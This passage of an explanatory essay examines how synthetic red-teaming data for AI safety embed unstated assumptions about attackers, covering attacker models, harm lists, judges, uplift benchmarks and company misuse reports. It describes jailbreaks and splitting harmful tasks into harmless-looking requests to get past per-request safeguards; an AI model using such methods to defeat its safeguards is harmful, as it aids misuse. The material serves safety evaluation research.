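# Hidden threat assumptions in synthetic AI safety data

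## How synthetic safety data are made and where assumptions about attackers enter

Synthetic safety data are prompts, conversations or scenarios that a language model has written, wholly or partly, and that developers use to train or test the safety of another model. Much of this material is used for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. Red teaming is automated when a model writes the attacks. In computer security, engineers usually start with a threat model, a written statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. AI red teaming often skips this step, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) complain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Beliefs about attackers still enter the data through smaller decisions about topics, examples and wording. Such beliefs are threat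 assumptions, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a thousand harmful requests, sends them to a chatbot and counts 36 replies that give help the chatbot should have withheld. The developer reports a failure rate of 3.6%. That figure describes those thousand requests, and applying it to the chatbot in use means assuming that real attackers will send similar requests in similar proportions, that the model left out nothing important, and that whoever marked the replies did so correctly.

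### The first attacks written by models

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, introduced the method. An attacker model writes test questions, a target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The researchers targeted a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and looked mainly for offensive language. Gopher also wrote the test questions. When prompted only for a list of questions to ask someone, it produced half a million, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

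The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, the chatbot failed more than 40% of the time, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had converged on one successful pattern. The chatbot was the same throughout, but each failure rate was measured against a particular attacker, and the experiment doesn't establish either rate as the chatbot's own.

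Paid human adversaries had earlier written questions to attack chatbots, and 36% of those questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the first machine-written batch. But 37 of the 100 phrases most strongly tied to the chatbot's offensive replies did not appear in the human data. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other. They also acknowledged that, in their own method, a biased attacker model writes too much about some groups and topics and too little about others, and a biased classifier can miss whole kinds of failure.

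### The production line

Later pipelines have more stages, and a threat assumption can enter at each.

Developers of synthetic safety data usually start from a list of harms. The list limits what can appear in the data and also defines completeness, since coverage is the share of threats in a chosen list or grid that have at least one example in the dataset. *SafetyFlow* (2025) used an AI agent to draw up its list of 7 dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories for a benchmark of 23,446 prompts. Full coverage of such a list shows only that the prompts match the list. *AgentDoG* (2026), which builds scenarios for AI agents that use software tools, draws one category independently from each of three lists (where a risk comes from, how the agent fails, what harm follows). Independent draws give unusual combinations a reasonable chance of appearing, but they also treat the source of a risk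 as unrelated to its consequence, which may not be true of real incidents.

An attacker model then receives seeds, the examples or harmful goals it starts from. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on ordinary requests that can lead to harm, began with 63 tasks and used models to expand them. It counts the human-written seeds separately from the generated instances because two generated requests may test the same decision in different settings. A dataset of thousands of requests can therefore come from only a few dozen ideas about what goes wrong.

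The instructions that accompany the seeds sometimes state a belief about attackers explicitly. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the published instructions for adversarial prompts ask for direct requests of one to three sentences, with no role-play, hypothetical framing or social engineering, because "Real users type concise requests, not essays." This empirical claim may well be true of most users, but the test then leaves out every attacker who puts more effort into a prompt.

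The attacker model then writes the prompts, and its tendencies determine whatever the instructions don't specify. It may rely on triggering cues, which are words or phrases alarming enough to mark a request as harmful by themselves. It may also write many prompts from one attack family, a group of attacks that use the same strategy in different words. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) uses quotas to guard against some of this. Its generator writes ten prompts for each harm label, which together must cover both of the benchmark's languages, single and multi-turn formats, and three levels of difficulty. Quotas make the proportions visible, but somebody still has to choose them, and writing ten prompts for every label amounts to treating every sampled harm as equally common.

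The generated prompts are then filtered. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, another model grades each prompt and rewrites the poor ones until a judge could score them. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) generated 40 candidate queries in each of four areas, including loneliness and substance use, and kept the best 20. Steps like these favour clear, well-formed prompts and risk removing ambiguous requests, which may be just what a distressed person or a careful attacker would type. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that silently dropping prompts for which generation failed leaves a gap in the data where the material was hardest to produce, so its own pipeline repairs those cases.

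A judge, either a classifier or a language model, decides whether each attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of harmful goals, that the judge counts as successful, so it depends on how the judge defines success and on the mistakes it makes. *NodeSyn* (2026) uses a pipeline that generates queries, collects responses and rates them automatically. Human reviewers who checked this pipeline found 60 errors, a rate of 8.57%, which is more than twice the 3.6% in the opening example. Such errors need not all push a result in the same direction, and some may come from the queries instead of the ratings, but a small failure rate is hard to interpret when the pipeline errs this often.

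Developers use the finished dataset to train the target model, to test it, or both. To test whether the model's defences generalize, they need held-out attacks, meaning attacks, attack families or settings that they kept out of training. If one pipeline supplies both the training and test sets, as in *AgentDoG*, a threat missing from its lists is missing from both, and the test cannot reveal the omission. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fixed tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. In each test, an attacker model that had supplied no training data wrote half the prompts. This is a better check, but its strength depends on how much that attacker differs from the one used for training.

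### Why developers use synthetic data

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 144 open text datasets for language model safety released between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 102 released since 2023, 21 consist entirely of prompts or questions written by language models, most often some version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Many others used models to expand a smaller human-written set. The paper calls this a trend, but it does not cover companies' private data.

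About half of the 144 datasets in the review were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Very few contain natural interactions between users and models, and 113 of the 144 (78.5%) are in English only. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from earlier datasets, which carried old choices forward. Synthetic data have therefore seldom replaced records of real attacks, and have more often replaced or multiplied researchers' guesses about them.

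Synthetic data are attractive partly because they can be produced cheaply and at scale. Perez and colleagues wrote in a summary of their work for DeepMind that paid testers are effective but expensive, which limits the number and variety of failures they find. Synthetic data can also protect users' privacy. The well-being study just described needed queries about eating disorders and substance use, and according to its methods section, none contained real user data. Before testing its voice models on real conversations for the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI had to check users' permissions, filter out ineligible recordings and strip personal details.

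Machine-written material can also spare people some unpleasant work. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), human annotators reviewed harmful prompts after a content warning and could skip any that distressed them. Synthetic data can also cover threats that have left no record to collect. OpenAI generates test prompts from its safety policies partly to reach situations that are rare or hard to sample, and Perez and colleagues suggested that their method could probe hypothesized harms from more advanced systems before anyone had seen them. Tests for such threats can still be worth running, but developers have only assumptions to base them on, which is a reason to state those assumptions.

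Some evidence suggests that models behave similarly whether harmful text was written by a person or a machine. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), models without safety training rewrote 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. A moderation tool still rated 184 of the rewrites as harmful, and tests on those 184 pairs showed no significant difference between the real and synthetic versions. But each rewrite took its topic and meaning from a real post, so the comparison only covers wording. It doesn't show whether a model that chooses its own topics would choose the ones that real people do.

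### What a failure rate averages over

A weighted average makes the effect of wrong proportions exact. Let t stand for a type of threat. Let q(t) be its share of the test data, p(t) its share of the harmful requests that arrive in deployment, and s(t) the rate at which the target fails on it. Then:

reported rate = Σ q(t) s(t)

deployed rate = Σ p(t) s(t)

where Σ means the sum over all threat types. Chouldechova and colleagues develop the same idea more formally. Their "probabilistic threat model" specifies what counts as success, a distribution over harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. An attack success rate is then an estimate for that distribution under those conditions.

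The table below shows an invented example with three types of attack: direct requests, role-play (the attacker presents the request as part of a fiction) and split requests (the attacker divides a harmful goal into innocent-looking parts).

| Threat type | Share of test data, q | Share in deployment, p | Failure rate, s | q × s | p × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
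| Role-play | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Split requests | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.036 | 0.236 |

The developer reports a failure rate of 3.6%, but in deployment the chatbot fails on 23.6% of harmful requests, more than six times as often. The judges made no mistakes, and the errors in the shares of direct requests and role-play happen to cancel, so the whole gap of 20 percentage points comes from the type of request that the data leave out.

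A bigger test with the same mix of requests would not help. With a thousand independent requests, sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.4% to 4.8%, and a million would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows more generally that even zero failures on the test distribution put no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, unless a further assumption links the two distributions.

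Reweighting helps only with threats that the data include. Suppose the developer later learns the true shares p(t). The first two rows of the table can now receive their correct weights, but the developer has never measured s(t) for split requests. The most that follows is that the deployed rate lies somewhere between 3.6%, if the chatbot never fails on them, and 43.6%, if it always does. (That the lower bound equals the reported rate is an accident of the numbers.)

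In practice, developers rarely know p(t) either. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and attacks ought to look different from that. Comparing the benchmarks with real attacks would require a large public corpus of attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none. Attackers also adapt, so if direct requests stop working, p(t) moves toward whatever still does. The formula also assumes that s(t) is the same in the test and in deployment, which is false if the attacker model's role-play is clumsier than a person's.

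Both rates count every failure once, so an insult weighs as much as usable help with a weapon. Weighting failures by severity gives the expected harm per harmful request, Σ p(t) s(t) w(t), where w(t) is the severity of a failure of type t. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide for teams that test their own applications, allows the number of prompts per risk to vary with real-world prevalence and severity. This can work if each risk's share of prompts is proportional to its prevalence times its severity and the developer publishes both values. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a threat has many prompts because it is common or because it is severe. It seems cleaner to keep w(t) separate from the prompt counts.

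### A sample of threats or a search for failures

Developers use test data as a sample to estimate how often a system fails, as discussed above, but they also use it to search for any failure at all. This second use was much of the original appeal of machine-written test cases. Perez and colleagues argued that these test cases need not be perfect, as long as a few among thousands or millions provoke harmful behaviour.

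For a search, whether a threat is present matters far more than the exact shares. In the invented example, suppose the developer replaces ten of the direct requests with split requests. If the chatbot has an independent 50% chance of failing on each split request, the chance that at least one of the ten exposes the weakness is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. But the expected failure rate rises only from 3.6% to 4.1%, which leaves the estimate almost as wrong as before.

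A search's findings remain valid regardless of the shares. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of red teaming as an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because threat assumptions limit where the attacker looked.

OpenAI's published tests show how much the two uses can differ. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on a set of difficult conversations that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI had introduced such sets because its earlier ones were nearing saturation, the point at which a benchmark's scores no longer separate the models of interest. On harassment, 82.2% of GPT-5.5's responses passed, so nearly 18% failed. OpenAI also replayed recent user traffic through the model and estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would violate the harassment policy.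 The first figure covers only hard cases about harassment and the second covers all turns on any subject, so their ratio means little. OpenAI warns that error rates on the hard set do not represent average traffic, and it calls the traffic estimate experimental.

Comparisons between models can also be distorted when the test prompts come from a search for attacks that work on some of those models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, written by attacker models that were instructed to defeat earlier models. The earlier models refused less often than Astra. OpenAI says this was to be expected, so the size of the gap partly reflects how the prompts were made.

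The GPT-Live card reports safety scores for voice models on both synthetic and real prompts. On emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, the score on synthetic prompts rose from 0.72 for the old model to 0.91 for GPT-Live-1. On prompts from real users it fell from 0.88 to 0.82, though the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI notes that real conversations often have more ambiguous context, longer histories and persistent attempts to steer the model. Both sets concentrate on difficult cases, so the scores don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. A developer with only the synthetic set would have seen a large improvement on emotional reliance and had little reason to investigate further.

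## Which harms and which attackers the scenarios include

If a developer's list of harms doesn't include romance fraud, an attacker model may still write a few such prompts under "deception" or "illegal activity". But filters and judges often use categories too, so these prompts can be removed later.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. One participant described running existing conversations through OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts, then keeping those whose answers Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked as harmful. A harm that neither tool had a category for was unlikely to reach the final dataset.

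The list also affects how much each harm counts. If a dataset is balanced by giving every category the same number of prompts, a harm gets more weight when it is split into more categories, even if nobody intended that. Suppose a list has five categories, including fraud and hate speech, with 100 prompts in each. A chatbot that fails on 30% of the fraud prompts and 2% of the others has an overall failure rate of 7.6%. Now suppose hate speech is split into four categories, one for each group under attack, with 100 prompts in each. Hate speech grows from 20% of the data to 50%, fraud shrinks from 20% to 12.5%, and the same chatbot's failure rate drops to 5.5%.

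Equal weights can also differ greatly from how often topics come up in real use. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark's results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, to estimate users' exposure to different harms. For each topic, they multiplied the share of prompts the model did not refuse by the topic's frequency in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones, about twice the rate. Hateful and toxic content is also nearly three times as common in WildChat, so the estimated exposure is about six times as high (roughly 69 per million queries, compared with 11). This calculation works only if the model refuses researchers' prompts and real users' prompts equally often.

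### What developers, researchers and incident records emphasize

People in different positions worry about different harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks developers name, the risks researchers name and the harms that have already occurred.

They drew the developers' view from 461,181 model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. The language model GPT-4o extracted risks from the rest, and removing duplicates left 2,863 distinct risks. The researchers' view came from the MIT Risk Repository, which gathers 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The actual harms came from 869 events in the AI Incident Database, a public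 collection built on news reports.

Rao and colleagues then compared how the three sources divide among the repository's seven categories. The table's first row combines two of these categories, and the researchers' figure in that row is what remains after subtracting the other five.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
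| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers concentrate on bias and toxicity (44% of their mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37%, compared with 24%). Researchers mention socioeconomic and environmental harm at more than four times its share of incidents, and they also give extra weight to privacy and overreliance on AI. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of incidents, slightly more than those three categories combined.

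Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. On malicious use, the evidence is much stronger for developers, whose 4% is less than a fifth of the 22% share among incidents. The researchers' 17% isn't far below 22%, and the difference could partly come from how GPT-4o sorted the incidents into categories. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository's hand-labelled risks, it agreed with the labels 83% of the time. Many of the disagreements involved malicious use and misinformation, which overlap with other categories.

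The developers' column also counts every mention of a risk, including repeats, for a total of 37,401. The 9,668 cards with real content contain only 2,672 distinct texts, so a few widely copied passages may have a large influence on the percentages. Counting repeats would be a flaw in a survey of what developers independently believe, but not necessarily in a study of how assumptions spread from one dataset to the next, since they spread through copying.

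A model card is also not a plan for red teaming. A developer may leave fraud out of the card because it depends on what a user does with the model. The incident database covers all kinds of AI, including a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. These figures therefore don't measure what synthetic safety data contains. They suggest which harms a developer is likely to think of when writing a list, and fraud does not seem to be high among them.

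Giving each category the same number of prompts would not correct this. With seven categories, each would get 14.3% of the data. Overreliance would then make up about seven times as large a share of the data as of recorded incidents, and malicious use about two-thirds as large a share.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only predefined, known risks, for example with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 are designed to find new instances of known risks. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers rarely consider, such as inputs that differ from a model's training data. Only two are designed to find behaviour that nobody had predicted. They also found that 79% of the benchmarks measure safety only as a pass/fail rate, and that only 36 distinguish levels of severity.

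The 81% figure is a weaker criticism than it seems, because a written list can only contain risks that somebody has thought of, and known risks still need testing. Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out, which is a more practical problem. Readers of the other 138 have to work out the omissions themselves, and may take a good score as evidence about harms that the benchmark did not test.

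### Who builds the datasets and how they define harm

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, all of whom had a background in computer science and 15 of whom were PhD students. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science, although one said that judging an answer about poison gas takes a professional.

Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts. One called it "a very hard exploration problem". People who see it this way measure their work by attack success rate, coverage and diversity, which help only after somebody has decided what counts as harm. The other two participants came from language processing research and treated red teaming as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction. They needed a definition of harm from the start because they scored their results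 against labels.

Ten participants reused existing datasets and usually adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. Two drew harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used set of 500 adversarial strings, and another built on the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset. Reusing a familiar dataset makes results easier to compare with earlier work, but papers that reuse the same list of harms do not provide independent judgements about what is dangerous.

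Some participants did make changes. One focused on illegal suggestions because he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a popular set of harmful requests, because the labels didn't match his understanding of the law. Both decisions may be reasonable, but a reader who sees only the final success rate can't tell they were made.

The study provides less evidence about companies, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited people through public datasets and only 3 of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed to take part. Companies that train widely used chatbots may employ specialists in biology, fraud or child safety, and their private datasets may be quite different from the public ones.

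### Languages and countries

Assumptions about where threats come from are easy to miss because choosing a dataset's language rarely looks like a decision about attackers. Most of the open safety datasets Röttger and colleagues reviewed are in English only, so they cannot be used to test how a model handles requests in Hindi or Spanish. Nine of the 22 interviewees worked in the United States, and none worked in Africa or Latin America.

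The interviews suggest how a particular country's norms and laws can shape the data. One participant's team wanted prompts about social stigmas. They collected candidates from papers and by asking people, then kept the ones that looked reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. A researcher working abroad could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. A dataset with a single "illegal activity" label has to follow some country's law, and the people who built it may not have chosen that country deliberately.

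Answers can also vary with the language of the question. One participant asked a model whether using a mobile phone for a long time would damage his eyesight. In English, the model harshly warned him that it would and added a sarcastic remark about going blind. In Chinese, it dismissed the worry and told him to carry on. This single observation doesn't show how often answers differ, but a test in only one language would have missed one of the two kinds of bad answer.

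Translating an English dataset would solve only part of the problem. A translated scam prompt still refers to the banks, police forces and government offices of the country where its author imagined the scam. Another participant said that, in ordinary conversation, a reply can be correct Korean and still sound odd to a Korean. Differences within one language matter too. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models assigned less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements to speakers of African-American English, which prompts written entirely in standard English could not have exposed.

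### The attacker in a typical test

Even a complete list of harms does not specify the attacker. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that existing safety tests concentrate on openly harmful requests and on tasks that an attacker could complete by other means. In effect, the attacker in these tests makes one blunt request and has no access to a search engine or another model. Similarly, in the interviews, 19 of the 22 practitioners focused on single-message attacks.

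Real attackers split harmful tasks into harmless-looking requests. Brown and colleagues cite a case OpenAI reported in early 2025, in which people seeking remote jobs under false identities used a chatbot to draft cover letters and prepare answers to interview questions. Any honest applicant might ask for the same help, so a judge who saw only one of these requests would have had little reason to object.

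An attacker may also have a second model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its files, and some of these models will answer harmful questions. If such a model already helps with a task, a guarded model that also helps adds little danger. Brown and colleagues therefore measure uplift, the extra success that the strong model makes possible:

uplift = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

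Here T is a set of harmful tasks. r_attack(T) is the share of those tasks the attacker completes by attacking the strong, guarded model, and r_weak(T) is the share a weak, unguarded model completes when asked directly.

If the weak model completes 80% of the tasks, uplift cannot exceed 20 percentage points, however capable or badly guarded the strong model is. Some older tests have roughly this limit. Brown and colleagues tried a range of models on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench with a simple jailbreak, and most of them, including weak ones, scored above 80%.

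Tests of dangerous knowledge can fail to trigger a model's safeguards. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and it covers material that could be relevant to weapons. But two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing, so it cannot show how well their safeguards resist attacks.

Brown and colleagues wanted questions that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse, and strong models would answer correctly if they were willing. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 on which three strong, compliant models agreed about the answer, and then the 1,227 of those that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused. Finally, they removed the questions that two weaker models could answer, which left 50 biology questions,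 about 1% of the original pool, along with some on cybersecurity.

Nearly all the questions GPT-4.1 wrote when asked for dangerous ones were unsuitable for measuring uplift, mostly because they were too easy or because guarded models did not treat them as harmful. Without the filters, the test would have had 96 times as many questions but would have been much weaker.

Brown and colleagues tested whether the new questions' difficulty reflected biology ability. They combined several existing tests into a general measure of that ability, then compared its ranking of ten models with each dataset's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the new questions and 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. With only ten models, both numbers are uncertain (very roughly, 0.75 to 0.99 for the new questions and −0.6 to 0.7 for WMDP), but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the gap comes from how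 the questions were selected. Brown and colleagues kept questions that strong models agreed on and weak models got wrong, and such questions tend to rank models by strength.

The choice of attacker strongly affected the results. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the questions when asked directly. The best of four established jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the task into harmless-looking requests raised it to 50.6%. A developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that the model was almost perfectly guarded. The pattern was weaker for models that refused less often, and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the established jailbreaks worked slightly better than splitting the task.

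The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates uplift, because refusals score zero while guesses are sometimes right. The weak model performed at about the level of guessing, which is about 25% if each question has four options, as in WMDP. On that assumption, GPT-5's uplift is roughly 25 points, not 49.

### Assumptions inside the harder test

The new benchmark has threat assumptions of its own. Its questions are multiple choice, so the attacker already has a short list that includes the right answer. A real attacker would have to come up with the answer and then carry out the laboratory work, which may be the harder part. The answer key is based only on agreement among three models, so it could contain mistakes that all three share.

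This dataset treats a question as harmful if Claude refused to answer it. Other companies' models often did not refuse the same questions. Asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 42% of them correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65% and OpenAI's o3-mini 78%. These models may have had weaker safeguards, or their developers may have considered many of the questions legitimate biology. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a dataset built from another company's refusals might have contained different questions.

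The attacker's resources are also assumptions. Brown and colleagues allowed twelve calls to the strong model per task, and in the main experiment they paired it with a weak model of 7 billion parameters. Better open-weight models raise r_weak, so uplift on a fixed set of questions can shrink over time even if the guarded model doesn't change. But the researchers reported similar uplift with stronger open-weight models, so the choice of weak model is less of a concern for their own result.

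With only 50 questions, sampling error alone is about 14 points in either direction for a score near 50%. The exact uplift is therefore uncertain, but sampling error can't explain the gap between GPT-5's scores of 1.3% and 50.6%. The general criticism of single-request tests seems well supported, at least for models that refuse most direct requests.

### Misuse that companies reported in 2026

Companies that run AI services observe some real attackers, and their reports can be compared with the scenarios. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. According to CyberScoop's summary, the report found that state-sponsored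 hackers no longer have the skill advantage that once set them apart from lone criminals. If this is right, developers should also include sophisticated attacks by non-government attackers in their scenarios.

Anthropic also uses the word "uplift" but considers three aspects of it: speed, scale and depth. A swindler who could already write a convincing message to one victim, and who now writes to thousands, gains a great deal under Anthropic's definition but nothing under a formula that only counts which tasks he can complete. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that speed can be a source of uplift, but their 50 questions don't measure it.

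Some of the misuse would look harmless in almost any dataset of single prompts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably from China, that generated social media comments claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity prices. Many people honestly hold this opinion. The harm came from a covert campaign posing as public opinion, which a judge cannot detect from one prompt and one answer.

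OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators set up a fake research organization and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the recruits apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and that much of the published material seems to have been their own research rather than AI text. The chatbot was one of several tools, so a scenario that treats the model's answer as the whole harm would miss most of this operation. A list of American concerns might well omit the operation's targets, which included Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

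These reports also cover fraud, which developers rarely mention in their model cards. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* described an operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet whose members used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams.

Google's reports concern a different assumption, that the attacker talks to a chatbot and then acts alone. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security business Mandiant, describes attackers who moved from asking chatbots for advice to having AI systems carry out stages of an attack, which makes the model "a participant rather than an advisor". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes attackers who increasingly use groups of autonomous agents. A dataset of questions and answers tests only the advice a model gives. To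 test whether a model would help carry out an attack, developers need scenarios with tools and several steps, such as those in *AgentDoG* and *BARC-Bench*.

Some evidence supports keeping direct requests in a test. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of another Anthropic study, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, and some of these users presumably asked for what they wanted fairly openly. But open requests are also the easiest to catch, and the study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught.

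### What records of misuse leave out

Recorded misuse is an imperfect standard for checking synthetic data, because it depends on what the company detects as well as on what attackers do. If n(t) is the number of attacks of type t and d(t) is the chance that the company detects one, the record will contain about n(t) × d(t) of them. Suppose attackers make 100 open attempts and 100 attempts that they spread over harmless-looking requests, and the company detects 90% of the open ones and 10% of the others. Its records will contain 90 open attempts and 10 spread-out ones. A developer who copied these proportions would give only a tenth of the dataset to spread-out attempts, although they make up half of the attacks and are the type the company is worse at detecting.

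Companies also select which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Its report devotes about 37 pages to cyber operations, 40 to influence operations and 4 to scams and fraud. In the incident database, fraud and targeted manipulation account for 15% of events. Neither the page count nor the percentage measures how common fraud is, because Anthropic chose cases it considered instructive and the database reflects what journalists covered. Investigators' priorities also affect which cases are found. The introduction to OpenAI's June report describes the company's aim of stopping authoritarian regimes and their proxies from misusing AI, and a company that looks for such campaigns will probably find more of them than of harms it isn't looking for.

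Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of jobs or of human judgement, are especially hard to record because, unlike a deepfake scam, they have no identifiable victim or date. They may never be logged as "incidents". Rao and colleagues therefore regard the researchers' emphasis on socioeconomic harm as foresight rather than a mistake. This is plausible, but the incident data can't confirm it, and the same defence could be made for almost any harm that hasn't happened yet.

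Records also lag behind the models. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that was illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). The safeguards on these models may have worked, attackers may have had less access to them, or misuse may have gone undetected. The report therefore mostly shows what people attempted with Anthropic's other models.

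The problem is worst for rare catastrophes. A record of 1,000 independent incidents with no catastrophes is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with catastrophes making up 0.3% of all incidents. If one catastrophe did 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary incident, that 0.3% would cause about 30 times as much harm as all other incidents combined. A developer who chose prompts in proportion to recorded incidents would include none about catastrophes.

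Incident records are more useful for finding gaps in a dataset than for setting its proportions. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus to make it more transmissible and better able to evade the immune system. One blocked request is almost no evidence of how often such requests occur, or even of whether the applicant meant harm. But it shows that a dangerous biology request can arrive as routine academic paperwork. A developer whose biology prompts all read like a terrorist's questions can add this form to the dataset without knowing how common it is. A threat's absence from the record, however, is a poor reason to remove it from a test, particularly if the threat would be catastrophic.

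## What the attacker model is told to do

After choosing which harms and attackers to cover, developers convey those choices to an attacker model. They can use instructions, seeds, or a persona, which is a short description of an imagined person whose viewpoint the model should adopt. Many pipelines combine these inputs, and any of them can introduce unintended assumptions.

### How instructions differ

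Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. They found that instructions vary along thirteen dimensions, and they went on to test four of these:

- Domain specificity. In a 2022 Anthropic exercise, people simply had to "make the AI behave badly". Other exercises named a single field, such as medicine or cybersecurity.
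- Length. Some instructions were a single line, like the list of questions that Perez and colleagues had Gopher continue. Others ran to more than 500 words.
- Examples. Some designers gave none, while others suggested topics or included complete attacks.
- Definitions of harm. Some designers never explained what would count as a harmful reply, while others defined several categories and gave criteria for each.

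The other nine dimensions are the participants' expertise, the system they attack and how they access it, the rules of conduct, the division of roles, the method for evaluating success, the required format, the limits on time or queries, whether participants work at the same time, and their incentives.

Several of these choices belong in a threat model, even though designers may make them for practical reasons. People in the reviewed exercises had between thirty minutes and two weeks, and PAIR, a common automated method, stops after 20 queries. Such limits keep costs down, but they are also assumptions about how patient an attacker is.

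Instructions for people and for models also tend to imply different attackers. People often receive rules of engagement, such as a ban on destructive actions. Designers often tell models that no legal or ethical limits apply, probably to keep them from refusing. They also often give the model a role such as "expert red-teaming assistant" but say little about what the expertise involves. The attacker in such a test is an unscrupulous expert in testing AI, unlike many of the swindlers and propagandists in companies' misuse reports.

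### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

Researchers already knew that language models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Feffer and colleagues wanted to know how much this sensitivity matters in red teaming and which features of the instructions cause it.

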